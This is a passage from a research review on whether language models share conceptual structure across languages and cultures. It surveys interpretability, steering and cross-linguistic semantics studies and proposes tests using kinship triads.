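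Wu and colleagues also showed that models use the shared states. They subtracted Llama 3's internal state for "Bad" from its state for "Good" and added the difference while the model continued Spanish or Chinese texts. The continuations became more positive, and the English words worked about as well as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents. This is evidence against completely separate schemes, at least for "good" and "bad". But sentences and their translations are meant to have the same meaning, so the study can't distinguish averaging from adjustment.

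### Features shared across languages

Anthropic looked at multilingual processing in more detail in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). The researchers broke down the activity of the company's now fairly old model Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, recurring patterns that tend to correspond to something recognisable, such as smallness. They then asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

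Of the 27 features the researchers identified as multilingual in this task, 20 were active in all three languages. Only 10 of the 27 were among the most influential in every language, so the model used the same features to different degrees across languages.

The researchers also tested what the features do by changing them. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. When they replaced "small" with "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". Replacing the features that track the prompt's language changed only the language of the answer. In the synonym experiment, the answer switched only when the change was unnaturally strong, at about four times the usual level of activity. English still had a special role, because the shared features for largeness were connected more directly to English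 words than to words in other languages.

To see how general this is, the team compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If each version activated 100 features and 50 were the same, the overlap would be 50/150, or 33%. The overlap was largest in the middle layers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

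Some of this overlap could have come from features that track something other than meaning, such as position in a text. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, checked this after noticing that overlap rises with the length of a text. In English paragraphs and their French translations, the last sentences shared more features than the first, while in unrelated paragraphs the last sentences shared fewer. These preliminary results suggest that the overlap reflects meaning and grows as the model processes more of the text.

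A model that has to store many languages might share concepts between them only to save space. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, therefore compared three separate versions of BERT, an early language model, each trained on only English, Chinese or French. Using about 1,650 sentences from *The Little Prince* in the three languages, they rotated one model's vectors to fit another's on half of the sentences and tested the fit on the rest. After allowing for the similarity between untrained models, the average correlation rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers.

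Some common structure therefore arises without shared storage, but a correlation of 0.154 is low enough to allow many differences. Some of these may be noise, and others may reflect how the languages themselves differ. The story had the same content in all three languages, so it was not a good way to find concepts that French and Chinese speakers divide differently.

### What averaging across languages removes

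*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) shows what can be lost when researchers keep only what languages have in common. The team studied EuroLLM-1.7B, a small European model, at 26 points during its training. They recorded its activity as it translated a word such as "mill" between many pairs of languages, and averaged the recordings. They then inserted the average while the model was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into another language, such as French. If the model produced *moulin*, the French for "mill", the averaged activity must have represented a mill in a form the model could translate into French.

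This worked early in training, and for most pairs of languages it was at least as accurate as the model's normal translation. But averaging sometimes changed which meaning the model translated. The French word *avocat* can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The model normally translated it as "avocado", but with the averaged activity it produced "attorney". The translation of the Spanish word *mañana* changed from "morning" to "tomorrow".

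The activity for a single language can therefore contain information that averaging over languages removes. Still, these cases involve ambiguous words rather than different ways of dividing up the world. French uses "avocat" for both lawyers and avocados, but French speakers don't think the two are alike. The study used only nouns from a set of human translations, so it provides little evidence about concepts that one language has and another lacks.

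### Words without exact translations

Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, studied emotion adjectives in several models trained on Korean and English, including 19 Korean words with no single-word English equivalent and 27 English words with no single-word Korean equivalent. They measured how close each word was to its nearest neighbour in the other language.

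They repeated this with 4,000 combinations of models, layers, alignment methods and samples of words in each direction. Words without an equivalent were further from their nearest neighbour than other words in 94% of the combinations for Korean and 97% for English. These percentages make the effect look stronger than it is, because the same few dozen words appear every time. A simple classifier gives a better idea of its strength. Given one word with an equivalent and one without, it would rank them correctly about 81% of the time for Korean and about 76% for English.

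The models had not simply attached each of these words to the nearest concept in the other language. Part of the effect could come from word frequency, since Körner and colleagues cite evidence that frequent words align better across languages. But even if the effect comes entirely from meaning, a model could still have a single scheme of emotion concepts, some of which have a name only in Korean. To establish that it has more than one scheme, researchers would have to show that it arranges the same emotions differently in the two languages.

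### Adding a second language

If a model kept a separate scheme for each language, learning Chinese should not change its English concepts. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this in *Double Trouble* by training 40 small models with 310 million parameters each. Some learned only English, and others learned English plus either Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

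The researchers first used 3,000 common English words to line up the vectors of each pair of models. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts lay on 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. A wedding dress, for example, might be nearer to "white" in one model and nearer to "red" in another. Two English-only models also differ a little if they start from different random numbers, so the researchers subtracted the average difference between such models.

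The difference between the bilingual and English-only models in where they placed English concepts was larger than this baseline. This held when both models had the same amount of English text, when they had the same total amount of training, and when their English texts had no documents in common. On average, the differences were largest in the middle layers, where the other studies found the most sharing between languages.

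The apparent size of the effect depends on the measure. When the models shared English documents, the average excess was 0.386 on the 50 contrasts, 0.042 for the cosines between pairs of concepts, and 0.015 for each concept's 25 nearest neighbours. The cosines are closer than the contrasts to what this report calls similarity structure. The three measures have different scales, but the last two figures suggest that the second language rearranged the concepts only slightly more than a different random start would.

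These results fit averaging and adjustment better than complete separation, because text in one language changed concepts in another. They don't show that the English concepts moved towards those of people who speak the added language, because Mukherjee and colleagues didn't compare the shifts with human judgements. For example, we can't tell whether a model that had learned Chinese moved its concept of a wedding dress towards red because of Chinese wedding customs. The study also didn't test whether adding the same amount of other material, such as computer code, has a similar effect. It had only one model per bilingual condition and didn't test what the models write.

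*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) also finds that models keep languages only partly separate. It suggests that a change made in one language will often carry over to related languages, with some side effects.

### Prompting in the local language

Prompting in a group's own language can help a model recall local facts. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on multiple-choice questions in 13 languages and in English, some about local culture and some culturally neutral. The models did better in English on the neutral questions, and the researchers used this gap to measure how well the models handle each language. Subtracting it from the gap on cultural questions should show whether the local language gives better access to local knowledge.

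In Telugu and Nepali, the models did 1.22 points worse than in English on neutral questions but only 0.27 points worse on cultural ones, which gives the local languages a relative advantage of 0.95 points. The points are log-odds, so an advantage of this size would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 72%. The advantage was positive in 98% of cases across the main set of models and languages.

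The method may exaggerate this advantage. The neutral questions come from an English test and were translated into the local languages, while the cultural questions come from local sources and were translated into English. If models do better with the original wording, perhaps because they saw it in training, they will score higher in English on the neutral questions and higher in the local language on the cultural ones. The subtraction then adds the two effects together. Native speakers removed poor translations of the cultural questions, which should reduce the problem but can't eliminate it.

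The questions also test knowledge rather than conceptual structure. A model may produce more facts about Nepali festivals when asked in Nepali and still judge which festivals are alike as an English speaker would. GPT-4's use of two Russian words for blue is better evidence that a prompt's language can affect categories, though it could reflect a change in words alone. Such effects can be small or inconsistent in other tasks, as the dispute over holistic and analytic answers shows.

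### Naming a country

Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much naming the country helps. They gave seven models questions with two options, one American and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. They asked the questions either in English with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" or in the local language with no mention of a country. The gap between the two conditions was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for one model in Bengali.

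| Model | Advantage of naming the country (points) | Similarity of stories, country not named | Similarity of stories, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 35 | 0.337 | 0.368 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 0.301 | 0.332 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20 | 0.298 | 0.323 |

Weak language skills could explain part of the gap, because the questions that named a country were in English and the others were not, but they probably don't explain most of it. The gap shrank dramatically when the researchers put a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, before the question. The models evidently contained the local knowledge, but the language of the question alone was not enough to bring it out.

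All four models also wrote more uniform stories when the prompt named a country, and an AI judge found those stories more stereotypical. The last two columns show how similar a model's short stories were when it wrote 30 for each of 24 prompts. The increase was small in GPT-4o, from 0.317 to 0.324. A model that writes the same kind of story whenever a prompt mentions Turkey may be describing Turkey's reputation more than using concepts that Turkish people share.

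### Assigning a persona

Personas make it even harder to tell whether a model is describing a society's concepts or using them. In *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja created simulated members of six small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Machiguenga of Peru. One model wrote a profile of each society's customs, economy and values, in some versions using web searches. GPT-3.5 then played a member of that society in economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger.

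The researchers report that the results "qualitatively" resembled those of real people where human data existed. This may be useful for planning a field study. But if the profile mentions that people share food, a generous offer shows only that the model can apply what it has just read. The researchers also acknowledge that the model may have seen the original experiments in training. The work on simulated individuals also showed that a persona can produce a plausible average without the differences among real people.

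### Steering a model towards a culture

Instead of changing the prompt, researchers can change a model's internal activity directly, which is known as steering. They record the activity for two contrasting sets of prompts, subtract one average from the other to get a vector v, and add this vector while the model is answering:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the model's normal activity at some layer and α sets the strength. The prompts might be the same questions with and without a country. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), they are dilemmas with two answers that express opposite values, and no country is named.

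Models contain information that could be used for steering. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) describes a simple classifier that used the activity of Gemma 2 9B to predict which of 22 cultures a statement was about. It scored 53.2%, compared with 4.5% for chance, even though some statements, such as "tea is popular", fit many countries. When a prompt did not specify a culture, however, the model overwhelmingly defaulted to English-speaking ones. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found that about 57% of the units linked to a culture were not linked to a language. Switching these units off made models worse at predicting text about the culture. Both results show that models store knowledge about cultures partly separately from languages, but a model needs such knowledge even just to describe a culture.

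Veselovsky and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B towards local answers without naming a country in the prompt. A vector made from one task, such as choosing a likely name, also worked on other tasks, such as choosing a city, and across languages. Stories written with steering were as varied as those written without a named country and less stereotypical than those written with one. They also found preliminary evidence of a single vector that moves answers towards whichever culture goes with the prompt's language. This looks more like a general mechanism for using local knowledge than a separate adjustment for each concept.

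Other attempts have been less successful. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) compared its own method with using one steering vector per country in Phi-4. The researchers suggest that a single fixed direction was a poor fit for a target with six cultural attributes, though they concede that a more thorough search might have found a better direction.

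There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that steering changes how a model groups things. If researchers add the same vector v to the states for two relatives, h₁ and h₂, the difference between them stays the same:

(h₁ + v) − (h₂ + v) = h₁ − h₂.

The distance between the two relatives at that layer therefore does not change. Later layers may process the shifted states differently and rearrange them, but researchers would have to check this. A steered model that suggests Turkish names might still group relatives, animals or colours as it did before.

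### A decisive test

To choose between the three hypotheses, researchers could extend the earlier triad test of kinship concepts by varying the language and a cultural cue separately. Grandparents would be good items because the Hindi words link those on the same side of the family (*dada* and *dadi* for the father's parents, *nana* and *nani* for the mother's), while the English words link those of the same gender.

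Researchers could therefore ask which two of these three people are most alike: a father's mother, a father's father and a mother's mother. The prompts would describe each relative instead of using a kinship term, which could give away the answer. Suppose English speakers pair the father's parents 20% of the time and Hindi speakers 60%. The table shows what each hypothesis might then predict for a model that got 90% of its information about relatives from English text. All the figures are invented.

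| Prompt | Averaging | Switching | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no cue | 24% | 20% | 24% |
| English, Indian cue | 24% | 60% | 34% |
| Hindi, no cue | 24% | 60% | 38% |
| Hindi, Indian cue | 24% | 60% | 48% |

If a model averages conceptual schemes, it would give the same answer in every context (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24%). If it switches between schemes, one clear cue would be enough to change the answer, and a second would add nothing. If it adjusts its answer, each cue would move the answer part of the way, so two cues would move it further than one.

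The cue should be indirect, such as a remark that the user lives in Delhi. In a separate condition, researchers would ask directly how most Hindi speakers group the relatives. A model that gave the Hindi answer only when asked directly would be describing the Hindi scheme without using it.

An average between 20% and 60% could also come from a model that switches to the Hindi scheme in only some conversations. Researchers could detect this by asking about many relatives in the same conversation. A model that switches should follow the Hindi pattern throughout some conversations and the English pattern throughout others, while a model that adjusts should give mixed answers within each conversation. The test should also include triads on which Hindi and English speakers agree. If the cue changed those answers too, it would be disrupting the model rather than making its concepts more Hindi.

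Researchers could next look inside the model and compare the distances between relatives in the middle layers under all four prompts. They could then push the representations of the two grandmothers apart during an English prompt and insert the altered states during a Hindi one. If this changed the Hindi judgements in the same way, the two languages would have to share at least part of a representation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes an old objection to treating similarity as distance, which is that people's similarity judgements break some of the rules that distances must obey. Researchers should therefore compare the choices themselves as well as any map they draw from them.

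Researchers would again have to test people first to find triads on which the two groups clearly disagree, because speakers of different languages can differ very little. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), people read stories and wrote the moral of each. Morals written in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and morals written in the same language were only 0.011 more alike.

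## A universal core and a variable periphery

In the story experiment, people who wrote in different languages drew much the same morals, but languages sort colours and relatives into very different categories. Whether AI models converge on "human concepts" depends partly on how much people's concepts overlap.

### Three pictures of the human target

Perhaps all people share a single conceptual structure, and the differences between samples are noise. If so, a model that matches the THINGS workers would match everyone else about equally well, and it would hardly matter whom researchers test.

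Another possibility is that people share a core of concepts, perhaps including water, dogs and mothers, surrounded by a periphery that varies. If a model converged on the core, researchers wouldn't need to specify which humans it resembles. Outside the core, calling a model's concepts "human-like" would mean little unless researchers named a population.

Or populations may differ in almost all their concepts, but only within limits that apply to all of them. Colour vocabularies seem to work this way, since most are efficient but few are alike. A model whose concepts fell within these limits would be human-like in a weak sense, though it might not match any real population.

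To distinguish these accounts, researchers need to know how well two samples from the same population agree, because samples from different populations will rarely agree more closely. The correlations below are invented.

| Picture | Two samples from one population | Two populations, core items | Two populations, other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One structure with noise | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Core and periphery | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
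| Family of structures | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the differences are only noise, they also shouldn't follow geography or culture.

### Words for the sky and the landscape

The best-known evidence for a universal structure comes from dictionaries. In *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*, Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2015) looked up the words for 22 basic meanings, such as sun, moon, water and mountain, in 81 languages from different families and regions. They then translated those words back to see which meanings shared a word. In Lakhota, a language of North and South Dakota, *wi* means both "sun" and "moon", so the two meanings are linked. The study treats two meanings as closer the more often they share a word across languages.

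The links formed three clusters, one for water, one for stone and mountains, and a looser one that joined earth and sky. The researchers then grouped the languages by region, climate, landscape and literary tradition, and built a tree of meanings for each group. For any three meanings, a tree shows which two are closest. In every group, sea and salt were closer to each other than either was to the sun.

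Youn and colleagues conclude that the structure is mainly universal, with no significant influence from culture or environment, but their figures support a weaker claim. The trees for the Americas and Oceania differed on 56% of all sets of three meanings. A tree can group three meanings in three ways, so unrelated trees would differ on about 67%. The two regions share some structure, but not much.

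The researchers found no influence of culture because the groups differed no more than random samples of languages did. But the random samples differed a lot from each other, so the test could easily have missed a real cultural difference.

### Which words line up

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, using fastText vectors learned from Wikipedia. For each pair of languages, they took a word's 100 nearest neighbours in one language and checked whether the translations of those neighbours were similarly close to the word's translation in the other. The English word "beautiful", for example, is close to "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). In French, *beau* is much further from the translations of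 these words (0.22, 0.32 and 0.20), which lowers the alignment score.

Words for numbers, times and close relatives lined up best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37 and "water" 0.28, while "move" scored 0.14 and "feather" and "branch" 0.12. These scores look less poor beside the researchers' benchmark, an average of 0.53 between two sets of vectors that both came from English text.

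Kinship terms aligned well even though languages group relatives very differently. This is possible because the measure depends on which words appear in similar contexts, not on which people a word covers. A language with separate words for a mother's sister and a father's sister may use both in much the same contexts as English uses "aunt". High alignment between two languages therefore doesn't mean that their words cover the same things.

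The pattern of differences is evidence against a single shared structure with random noise. Word meanings aligned more closely between societies that shared more of 92 cultural traits, even allowing for geographic distance and shared linguistic history. Part of this relationship could reflect what people in each culture write about on Wikipedia, but the main findings also held for film subtitles.

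Thompson and colleagues also tested why their result differed from Youn and colleagues' result. When they measured alignment by shared words instead of vectors, the link with culture disappeared, so the method seems to explain much of the disagreement. The vector measure was better than the shared-word measure at predicting people's ratings of how well Dutch and English words translate each other. But its correlation with those ratings was only 0.33, so both measures miss much of what people mean by a word.

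### Similar neighbourhoods, different maps

Languages may group the same things together but differ in how those groups relate. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, 2023) tested this in 35 languages by comparing distances between words in the same cluster, such as "earth" and "sun", with distances between words in different clusters, such as astronomy and religion.

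Languages matched each other more closely within clusters of words than between them. With ten clusters, the correlation was higher within clusters by an average of 0.038 for vectors from Wikipedia. The gap was small, but it grew as the researchers divided the words into more, narrower clusters.

They found a gap of 0.058 in a second source, 38,500 English essays by people with 35 native languages. This source avoids the problem of choosing translations, because everyone wrote in English. The gap also suggests that people carry some associations from their first language into their second. But 1,100 short essays per language is very little text for learning word vectors.

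Concrete words also varied less between languages than abstract ones. Thompson and colleagues had not found this, and Lewis and colleagues attribute the different result to their larger, random selection of words and to their use of all distances instead of only those to near neighbours. When they retested the 22 words that Youn and colleagues had used, languages spoken closer together had more similar patterns for 20 of them, so even "sun" and "water" showed geographical variation.

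AI models show a partly similar pattern. Gröger and colleagues argued that models agree on near neighbours but not on overall distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) replies that this comparison confuses scale with precision. In its tests, more capable vision and language models agreed better on which items are related, both among neighbours and across the whole set, but much less on exact distances. If the same is true of languages, their shared core might consist of relations, such as sea being closer to salt than to the sun, but not how much closer.

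### Emotion words

Emotions are a good test of the idea of a family of structures, because people share the same bodies but may interpret their feelings differently. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, studied 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages from 20 families. Like Youn and colleagues, they looked for words that cover more than one concept. For example, the Persian word *ænduh* covers grief and regret. In a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, *dard* covers grief and anxiety.

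The researchers sorted the emotions into clusters for each language family and compared the clusters using the adjusted Rand index. The index averaged 0.09 for emotions, barely above chance, and 0.35 for colours. Sparse data can lower the index, so they repeated the analysis using only the comparisons that were clearly above chance, and the averages rose to 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours. Families that were geographically closer had more similar clusters.

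Yet across the families, how pleasant an emotion is and how much it arouses the body predicted its cluster far better than four other properties, such as how much control it involves. Pleasantness was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 families tested, and arousal in the other six. Most languages keep pleasant emotions apart from unpleasant ones, but they group the unpleasant ones differently. The Tai-Kadai languages of Asia group anxiety with fear, while the Austroasiatic languages group it with grief and regret.

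Even this has exceptions, since some Austronesian languages have one word for both pity and love. The pleasantness and arousal ratings also came from 200 online participants, so the analysis assumes that these ratings apply to speakers of all the languages.

Majid, in *Mapping words reveals emotional diversity*, raises a more basic objection. Jackson and colleagues treat grief and regret as two concepts everywhere and examine which words cover them. Persian speakers may instead have one concept, just as speakers of a language with a single word for green and blue may have one colour category. Majid thinks there could therefore be even more variation than Jackson and colleagues found. The objection also applies to the other studies that start from a fixed list of meanings, because the shared structure they find may come partly from the list.

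### Two proposals for what everyone shares

Some researchers have predicted what the universal core should be. The anthropologist Brent Berlin, co-author of the early study of colour terms, proposed that people everywhere arrange living things in a few ranks. Broad life forms such as "tree" and "fish" contain generic kinds such as "oak" and "trout", which may contain narrower ones such as "white oak". In his account, the generic rank matters most.

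American students generalise more readily to all trout than to all fish, and the same research group found that Itza' Maya also favoured the generic rank, the level of trout and oak. This supports the idea of a universal core. But the students know less about oaks than about trees in general, so they don't use the generic rank for everything.

The anthropologist Eugene Hunn criticised Berlin's approach for neglecting the practical uses of plants and animals. Another anthropologist, Ralph Bulmer, described people in New Guinea who do not class the cassowary, a large flightless bird, with the birds. Berlin's ranks could still hold in such cases, because they describe the structure of a classification rather than what belongs in each group. Two communities can both have life forms and generic kinds but put the cassowary in different places. The ranks are therefore better evidence that people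 share a constraint on how they classify than that they share a set of concepts.

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka claimed that certain meanings occur in every language and can define all the others. *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023) puts their number at 64. They include "someone", "know", "good", "bad" and "because". Her claim is stronger than the common view, described in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), that every language can express the same thoughts if speakers can use whole sentences. English speakers can say "my father's elder brother", for example, but that doesn't show that they group uncles as Hindi speakers do.

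Critics have looked for languages that lack one of the proposed meanings. The linguist Daniel Everett argues that Pirahã, a language of the Amazon, has no word for "all", which is on Wierzbicka's list. Her theory allows a word to express a universal meaning alongside other meanings, so a defender could say that a broader Pirahã word has "all" as one of its senses. But then it is hard to say what would count against the theory. As with Majid's question about *ænduh*, linguists often can't agree whether a word has two meanings or one broad one.

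*Language Unalignability* (2026) tries to define the opposite case, pairs of concepts that no mapping between two languages can match closely enough. Honorifics are one example, because translating them into a language with few honorifics merges distinctions that speakers of the first language have to make. But the definition depends on which model supplies the vectors and how much distortion the researcher tolerates, so a different choice could change whether a concept counts as unalignable.

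### One story in three languages

Zada and colleagues found some common structure in three language models trained separately on English, Chinese and French, then looked for it in people's brains. They used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince*, each in their native language. They predicted each listener's brain activity using vectors from the model for that language, then compared the predictions with the average activity of people who heard the story in another language.

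The predictions were only slightly worse across languages than within one, and they succeeded and failed in nearly the same parts of the brain. The map of where they worked across languages had a correlation of 0.974 with the map for a single language. This does not mean that the listeners' brain activity was 97% alike.

Predictions across languages were, however, clearly worse in brain areas that process speech sounds. The team also ran versions of the story in 55 other languages through a multilingual model. The more a language's vectors resembled the English ones, the better they predicted the brain activity of English listeners. In the separately trained models, English and French also matched each other better than either matched Chinese.

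The shared story probably accounts for much of the agreement between listeners. The book was written in French, and professional translators try to preserve its meaning, so when the prince asks for a drawing of a sheep, all three groups think about a sheep at the same point. This shows that people understand a good translation in similar ways, but not whether they would group the sheep with a goat or with grass. Zada and colleagues acknowledge that the translations and the book's simple language could both have reduced the differences between groups.

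Translated text in the training data could also make models agree, because they would be learning from versions of the same articles. This is unlikely to explain all of the agreement here. The English and Chinese models both learned from Wikipedia, where some Chinese articles are translated from English, while the French model learned from old newspapers. If translated articles were the main cause, the English model should have matched the Chinese one best, but it matched the French one better. However, English and French are related languages from neighbouring cultures, so this comparison can't show how much the translations contributed.

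*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) examined NLLB-200, a Meta model that learns directly from translations and covers 200 languages. After the study removed each language's average vector, different concepts were 2.46 times as far apart as translations of the same concept, up from 1.15 before. The languages clearly share structure in the model, but a model has to treat translations as equivalent in order to translate, so this is poor evidence that speakers of those languages share the same concepts.

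Researchers could reduce the influence of translation by using texts that people wrote independently in each language about similar events, such as weddings or floods. They could also filter translated text out of the training data and measure how much the agreement between models falls.

### Is there a core before anyone looks for it?

In any study, people will agree more on some concepts than on others, so researchers who define the core as whatever people agree on will always find one. The idea of a universal core is testable only if researchers can say beforehand which concepts belong to it.

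Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, come closest to doing this. They drew on brain research to choose 13 dimensions, including colour, taste, touch, number, emotion and social life. They described each of 1,016 concepts in 53 languages by how close its word was to words for each dimension. These descriptions correlated between languages at about 0.56 on average, compared with 0.40 for descriptions based on the whole vocabulary. Only about 0.5% of random sets of 13 dimensions did as well.

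They also asked 253 people in eight countries, each with a different language, to rate 207 basic words on the same dimensions. A pattern common to all participants accounted for 66% of the variation, and differences between languages for only 4%. The rest is presumably individual differences and noise.

This is the best evidence for an independently defined core, but that core is rather general. Almost everyone will say that "red" has more to do with colour than with number, and such easy judgements raise the shared figure. Hindi speakers would probably give a father's mother and a mother's mother nearly the same 13 ratings, although Hindi has different words for them. The researchers also chose the words for each dimension by hand, and the brain research came from only a few industrialised countries.

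The remaining differences in ratings were smaller between languages from similar climates, even after the researchers allowed for culture, geography and linguistic history. This result rests on only 28 pairs of languages, because the rating study covered eight, but the team also found a climate effect in the 53-language comparison.

Other studies differ on what is most widely shared. In *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, Wang, Qin and Liu (2026) used two multilingual models to compare 196 basic concepts across 81 languages.

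| Study | More alike across languages | Less alike |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | numbers, time, kinship | natural kinds, common actions, artefacts |
| Lewis and colleagues | concrete words | abstract words |
| Jackson and colleagues | colours | emotions |
| Wang and colleagues | numerals, time, colours, properties | nature and movement |

Two of the four studies ranked numbers and time among the most shared concepts and nature among the least. Yet Youn and colleagues found a universal structure in words for nature, and many of the concrete words that aligned well in the study by Lewis and colleagues also name natural things. Numbers may align well because counting systems, although invented by people, impose the same order on them.

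The agreement Wang and colleagues found was also very low. The overall correlation between two languages averaged about 0.09 in one model and 0.07 in the other. They gave the models single words without context, which may be a poor way to measure meaning, so these figures probably understate how much speakers share.

Words may also hide differences in concepts. Pera, Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts*, analysed 2.6 billion drawings of 344 things from an online game. People drew most things in more than one common form, such as pizza as a slice or a whole pie. Countries with similar drawings also tended to have similar values, and drawings matched cultural distance 32% more closely than words did.

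Part of this advantage may come from the method. The word comparison used each country's main language, so it couldn't distinguish countries that share a language. Players also had only 20 seconds to draw, and some of the "forms" reflect drawing habits, such as whether a fish faces left or right. But the study gives a good reason not to treat agreement between words as agreement between concepts.

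Researchers could instead define the core as what children learn first. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which a program matched new words to pictures by comparing their relations to concepts it already knew. It chose correctly between two possible matchings about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and 90% with 83. It did better when it learned concepts in the order children do. Early concepts may therefore be a useful foundation for learning others, but the experiment doesn't test whether children in different cultures start with the same ones.

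These studies are evidence against a single shared conceptual structure with random variation, because differences between languages follow culture, distance and climate. The findings fit a family of structures under common constraints somewhat better than a sharp division into core and periphery, because agreement varies by degree and researchers who use different methods find the most agreement on different concepts.

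### Harm and fairness

There is little direct evidence on whether moral concepts belong to a shared core. Wierzbicka's list includes "good" and "bad" but not "harm" or "fair", and she has argued that "fair" has no exact equivalent in many other languages. Lewis and colleagues expected abstract meanings, such as "injustice", to vary more between languages, and found that abstract words in general did.

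Some cases of harm are probably universal, such as breaking a child's arm, but people disagree about whether someone can harm a fetus, a dead person or a sacred grave. Similarly, people everywhere may think it unfair for one of two partners to take everything they earned together, but they disagree over whether to split it equally or by the work each did. A model could learn the clear cases perfectly and still have to follow one group or another on the disputed ones.

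### If convergence needs only the core

A defender of convergence can reply that the claim only requires agreement on the core. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts agreement where the environment has one best summary, not where several would do equally well. On this view, the boundary between the two blues that Russian distinguishes is a local convention, and a model that puts it in the wrong place may still have learned what colour is. People from different cultures also trade, translate and raise children together, which would be difficult if their concepts had little in common.

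If human concepts share a universal core, variation alone doesn't refute convergence. But the claim of convergence then covers only that core, and most current tests can't confirm even this narrower claim. Suppose that 80% of the triads in a test have the same answer everywhere, and that Americans and Indians give opposite answers to the other 20%. A model that always answers as Americans do scores 100% against American data and 80% against Indian data. Researchers who have only the American data can't tell how much of the score comes from shared concepts and how much from American ones.

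To test the reply, researchers would have to choose the core items beforehand, for instance from the dimensions Fu and colleagues used, and collect judgements on all the items from several populations. They could then score models separately on the core items and the rest. If models trained mainly on Chinese and models trained mainly on English both matched all the populations on the core items, the defender would be right about the core. Researchers would still have to say whose concepts a model had learned outside the core, where much of fairness may fall.
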